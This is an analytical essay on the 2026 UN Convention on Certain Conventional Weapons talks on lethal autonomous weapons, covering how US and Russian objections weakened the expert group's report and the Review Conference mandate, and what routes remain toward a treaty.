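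On Friday, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that agreement was in doubt. The group adopted its report, but only after heavy cuts. *The Washington Post* later reconstructed the day from documents and three people familiar with the closed discussions. According to IANS's summary of that story, *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), American and Russian diplomats spent nearly fifteen hours revising the text. They had it stripped of the requirement that LAWS operate predictably and reliably, the reference to ethical considerations, and a human review of targets identified by AI. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations.

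Other evidence supports much of this account. Predictability and reliability were still in the draft on Thursday afternoon, when Peru and Stop Killer Robots welcomed them. According to the UN transcript of the Review Conference's preparatory meeting the following week, Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of guidance on applying human judgement in practice. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. France listed further omissions, including reviews of modified weapons and limits on systems changing their own mission parameters.

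The newspaper's report that a human review of targets was deleted is harder to match with the drafts. Under the December text, a human would assess legal obligations, particularly regarding the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The text did not include a requirement for a human to approve each target, which would fit badly with weapons that select targets without human intervention. If the deleted passage came from that sentence on legal obligations, the newspaper's description overstates it.

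### The reasons the two states gave

Neither government answered the *Post*'s questions, but both had explained many of their objections in the open meetings. The American delegation described its concerns as technical. It said the text had to state legal principles accurately and clearly distinguish them from anything that was not law, and that states' obligations differed depending on which treaties they had joined. On Thursday it said it "cannot accept" the paragraph on reviewing modified weapons, and after the adoption it said the group had simply needed more time on this subject.

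The chair also explained that predictability and reliability were disputed because some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms of IHL. That is a better reason to define the words or present them as good practice than to delete them. It is an even weaker reason to delete ethical considerations, which the December text had already placed under "should".

Russia objected to "It is prohibited" as unsuitable for an expert group's report and proposed "must not be used", insisting that the meaning would not change. Norway agreed that the meaning was much the same but wanted a clear prohibition because it reflected the two-tier approach. Russia also called the paragraph on modified weapons redundant. In a statement the following week, Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted states to decide for themselves the "specific forms and methods" of human control. Detailed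 measures in an international text would limit that freedom, however they were worded.

Russia and the United States sometimes disagreed. Russia asked the chair to restore a clause saying that IHL applies "regardless of the technology used". The United States resisted because some rules, such as those on mines and incendiary weapons, depend on the technology.

President Trump had also ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons in June, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a summary of the *Post* story by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The existing directive, from 2023, contains several provisions similar to those deleted in Geneva, so the United States was objecting to safeguards close to its own rules.

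### What remained, and who supports it

In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the adopted elements still include a characterisation, prohibitions, measures to reduce risk, and rules on responsibility. They also require that people can understand how a LAWS will be used and what effects to expect. The wording on the human role is now "control and human judgement", in which "human" describes only "judgement", the word the United States has long preferred. France and Italy still read the report as confirming that humans exercise the control. The United States praised these paragraphs as a critical advance.

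Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not fully reflect the talks' progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

More states had come to support negotiating from the group's text. In September 2025, 42 of them said in a joint statement that they were ready to do so, which Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes as a highlight of that session. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, which is part of Stop Killer Robots, counts 46 states by the end of 2025. Another 26 joined in March 2026, when the African Group made a statement, and four more joined in the final session. Seventy of these 76 states are parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

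These states had endorsed different versions, from May 2025 to the July 2026 draft, so the count does not measure support for the text that emerged on the last day. The ICRC's favourable assessment was also of the July draft, and predictability and reliability were among the elements it had said the parties must keep. Austria and Switzerland both regretted the cuts but still wanted to start negotiations from the adopted text.

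## Why has the consensus format produced no instrument?

Most of the obstacles to an instrument appeared within one week at the Seventh Review Conference. It opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni and ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November. The parties had to decide what the expert group should do with the elements agreed in September.

### The proposals and the agenda dispute

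Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the group to negotiate a protocol within a year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). On 23 October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair one of the conference's main committees, circulated a draft mandate with the same goal but a later deadline (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States asked for a non-binding instrument and a five-year mandate. The table compares these proposals with the decision in the conference's final document, as described in a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞 2026, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*).

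| | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peru's ambassador | A protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day of the Review Conference. It also objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, according to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they had to drop the formal review of how the convention and its protocols were working, which is the purpose of the conference. As in earlier disputes, they moved to informal talks.

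### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Most of the public detail about the closed talks comes from Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He writes for Spoiler Alert, a newsletter of the advocacy group Lex International that favours a treaty. He reports that a clear majority backed Peru's draft early in the week, but that by Thursday evening all its main provisions were in square brackets, which usually mark disputed text. Some delegations wanted "consider and formulate" in place of "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" in place of "protocol".

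A new draft on Friday afternoon proposed a "framework protocol", a term that puzzled delegates because the CCW is itself a framework for protocols. Overnight drafts changed this to an ordinary protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then to a similar instrument without the presumption. At about two in the morning the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three the text said "elaborate" instead and no longer mentioned them.

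If this sequence is right, the supporters of a treaty gave up the protocol before Russia's last refusal, hoping to win over both Russia and the United States. According to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), a Brazilian diplomat gave Politico a similar account, saying that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

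### What the group must now do

The adopted mandate instructs the Group of Governmental Experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" without prejudging its nature. The instrument is to specify the principles and requirements of international humanitarian law that apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. The group must examine how existing law applies, which measures would help states comply, and whether the law needs codifying and developing. In its report, it must also recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

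The group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Its chair will brief the parties' annual meeting that November, and the group will report to the 2028 meeting.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story. Negotiators quoted by NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) said the deal was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still function. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate, but thought the large majority in favour sent a strong signal. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

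Nakamitsu is right about the text, because the group must now draft an instrument, whereas the previous mandate required only a set of elements. For the first time, the group must also make a recommendation on the option of a binding protocol. But it adopts its report by consensus, so Russia or the United States can stop it from recommending one. Supporters of a treaty can also block a recommendation for a voluntary text, so another undecided report in 2028 is quite possible.

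### The case against binding rules, and for them

The United States argued in its paper of 4 November that states could revise a non-binding instrument more easily as technology and military practice change, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions. The CCW's history gives some support to the point about revision, since the parties took until 1996 to rewrite the 1980 mines protocol. The point about speed is weaker because the first version of the American text would be due two years after the seven states' draft protocol, although the protocol would then need twenty ratifications.

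Russia still considers existing international humanitarian law sufficient, and its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called it "premature" to argue that the time had come for restrictions or prohibitions. Israel also considers existing law adequate and stresses that autonomous functions can make attacks more precise. India has defended the CCW as the right forum but considers a binding instrument premature, and it has warned against controls that would widen the technological gap between states.

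China has said it could support a binding instrument when conditions are ripe, but only against "unacceptable" weapons. Its definition covers only weapons that are lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate, and able to learn and expand their own functions. A Harpy cannot learn or expand its functions, so the ban would not cover it, and China could support such a treaty without giving up much.

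The larger European states also stopped short of demanding a protocol. France called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany for an "international instrument". Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey resisted binding rules. A year earlier, Britain's paper for the parties, United Kingdom (2025), had described the group's discussions as "constructive and detailed" and credited the rolling text with much of the progress.

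The seven states answered that the open questions belonged in a negotiation, because another round of discussion would only repeat the previous ones. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, also said a binding instrument was urgently needed. The ICRC repeated its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and wanted a treaty to also ban those whose behaviour users cannot predict. It noted that the expert group had confirmed general principles of IHL but not agreed on the content of specific prohibitions and restrictions.

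Every delegation accepts that distinction and proportionality apply to a Harpy, but in September they could not agree whether IHL requires a weapon to be predictable. That is a problem for the claim that existing law suffices, because if governments read the law so differently, soldiers and courts may too. The disagreement is a good reason to write the rules down, but it does not prove that they must be binding, since detailed guidance could also settle some of these questions. However, guidance would not create new duties, and a prohibition on targeting people would go beyond what many states think IHL already requires.

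The other main objection is that rules achieve little if the military powers don't join them. Japan told the UN in 2024 that effective rules needed consensus and the participation of the states with advanced technology. 日本時事新聞 describes the security concern that a protocol without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would constrain Japan but not its neighbours.

### One veto or several

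Russia's veto is a large part of the reason the talks have produced no instrument. Russia obstructed the group in 2021 and 2022, and in November 2026 it rejected the word "negotiate", which the other delegations had apparently been ready to accept. Most states wanted a stronger outcome. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count at the midpoint of the conference. If all 98 are parties to the convention, they make up about three-quarters of its membership. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) gives the campaign's worldwide count as 130 states, with only about a dozen opposed.

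Without Russia's objection, the conference might have agreed to "negotiate" but probably not to a protocol. The United States had set out its opposition to binding rules in writing, and several of its allies at least partly shared it. Any of these states could have objected in Russia's place. As long as Russia refuses openly, the others do not have to object, so the public record does not show which of them would have objected alone.

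Even a protocol adopted by majority vote would not have bound Russia or the United States without their consent, but they still have reasons to prevent its adoption. A protocol would make weapons they are both developing harder to defend politically, and it could influence how allies and courts interpret the law that already binds everyone.

### Opposition in any forum

These governments would want the same things under a different voting rule. In October 2026 the United States and Russia both voted against a resolution calling for negotiations in a General Assembly committee, where neither has a veto. The same month the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Armed forces are already organising around these weapons, which they were not doing with blinding lasers in 1995.

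Opposition is not fixed, however. The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 but turned against them in 2025. The refusal of a few powers would explain their absence from a treaty, but it does not explain why the other states have not made one without them. They have not done so partly because of the consensus rule and partly because the majority has chosen to keep working under it.

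### Definitions, time and money

Disagreement over what LAWS are slowed the talks, especially in the early years, but it cannot explain why the parties failed to agree to negotiate in November 2026, because the group had adopted a characterisation by consensus two months earlier. In the last two days, the parties disagreed mainly about the legal form and purpose of the instrument. The definition may become an obstacle again once a draft attaches prohibitions to it, because states will then want to know which of their own weapons it covers.

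The talks have also been short of meeting time. Unpaid contributions forced the cancellation of the session planned for August 2017, and the group has usually had ten days a year or fewer. Reaching Critical Will reported that the parties' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes. The parties had agreed on a shortened format and skipped the general debate, so the 42 states that had submitted a paper calling for negotiations could not argue for it there. The meeting did fix the dates of the 2026 sessions.

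More meeting days have not reliably produced more agreement. The twenty days of 2021 ended without recommendations, whereas ten days a year from 2024 to 2026 produced the agreed elements. In its briefing in Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the Dutch delegation attributed some of this to continuity, since the group had never had a three-year mandate before. Cost is not a serious barrier either, because the conference estimated ten days of meetings at $348,700, a small sum for 128 states. When the parties settle for ten days instead of twenty-five, it is mostly because some of them have little desire to negotiate. Disputes over observers also use up time that delegations could spend on the text.

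### What the CCW achieved, and what it could not

CCW parties have agreed on rules by consensus when the major powers had to give up little. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers banned a weapon that no army depended on, and it still allowed rangefinders and other military lasers even if they might blind someone incidentally. The Pentagon had dropped its opposition weeks before the parties adopted the protocol. The 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war banned no weapon, and it qualified many duties with words such as "where feasible". The United States, Russia, China and India have accepted both protocols.

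The parties tightened the CCW's protocol on mines in 1996 but would not ban anti-personnel mines, so Canada invited willing states to write a treaty outside the convention. They negotiated it in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa that December. The United States took part in Oslo but left when the others refused an exception for Korea.

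Norway started a similar process on cluster munitions after the CCW's 2006 Review Conference failed to agree on a negotiating mandate, and 107 states adopted that treaty in Dublin in 2008. The CCW kept working on the subject, and in 2011 the United States and other military powers supported a CCW protocol that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About fifty states that supported strict rules also used the consensus requirement, blocking the protocol because it would have legitimised weapons they had already banned.

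Both treaties changed their members' behavior. States that joined the mine ban have destroyed more than fifty million stockpiled mines, and members of the cluster munitions convention have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared. The stigma also influenced some states that didn't join. The United States never joined the mine ban but barely used anti-personnel mines for decades.

The war in Ukraine has shown the limits of these gains. Russia, which belongs to neither treaty, has used both weapons extensively. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland then left the mine ban because of the threat from Russia, and Lithuania also left the cluster munitions convention. These withdrawals support Japan's worry, at least for states with a dangerous neighbour outside the treaty. Still, most members stayed,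 and states will not quickly replace the stockpiles they destroyed.

Autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatise than mines. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but a drone that needs an operator's approval for each target may look identical to one that does not, and a software update alone may turn one into the other. A treaty among willing states would therefore depend heavily on their own weapons reviews and on what they told each other. It would affect its members' purchases and exports more than wars between states outside it.

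### Moving the talks to the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by vote and includes the states outside the CCW. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States against | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | A UN report on states' views |
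| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Completion of the CCW elements, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Negotiations on an instrument in the CCW |

On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution that called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The resolution did not require the instrument to be binding, so these votes cannot all be counted as support for a treaty. The campaign counts only 130 states in favour of a binding instrument, because support shrinks as the commitment becomes more specific.

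The Assembly has adopted a blocked treaty before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. Supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. The United States voted in favour, and China joined the treaty in 2020. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons also came out of a process the Assembly had started, but no nuclear-armed state took part in the negotiations.

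For autonomous weapons, the nuclear treaty is the closer parallel at present, since the United States and Russia object to binding rules in principle. States that want to stay in the CCW can also point out that its talks got both countries to agree to the September elements, which a separate treaty conference might not have done. Leaving would risk losing that influence over them. Løvold concludes instead that states serious about protecting people must now work elsewhere. Belgium had warned in October that failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW.

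States could keep attending the GGE in 2027 while preparing a treaty in New York or in a separate process, much as work on cluster munitions continued in the CCW alongside Norway's initiative. They would first need a new mandate, because the October resolution left the negotiations with the CCW. A vote on that mandate would force governments such as France, Germany and Japan to decide whether they want a treaty even without the United States and Russia.
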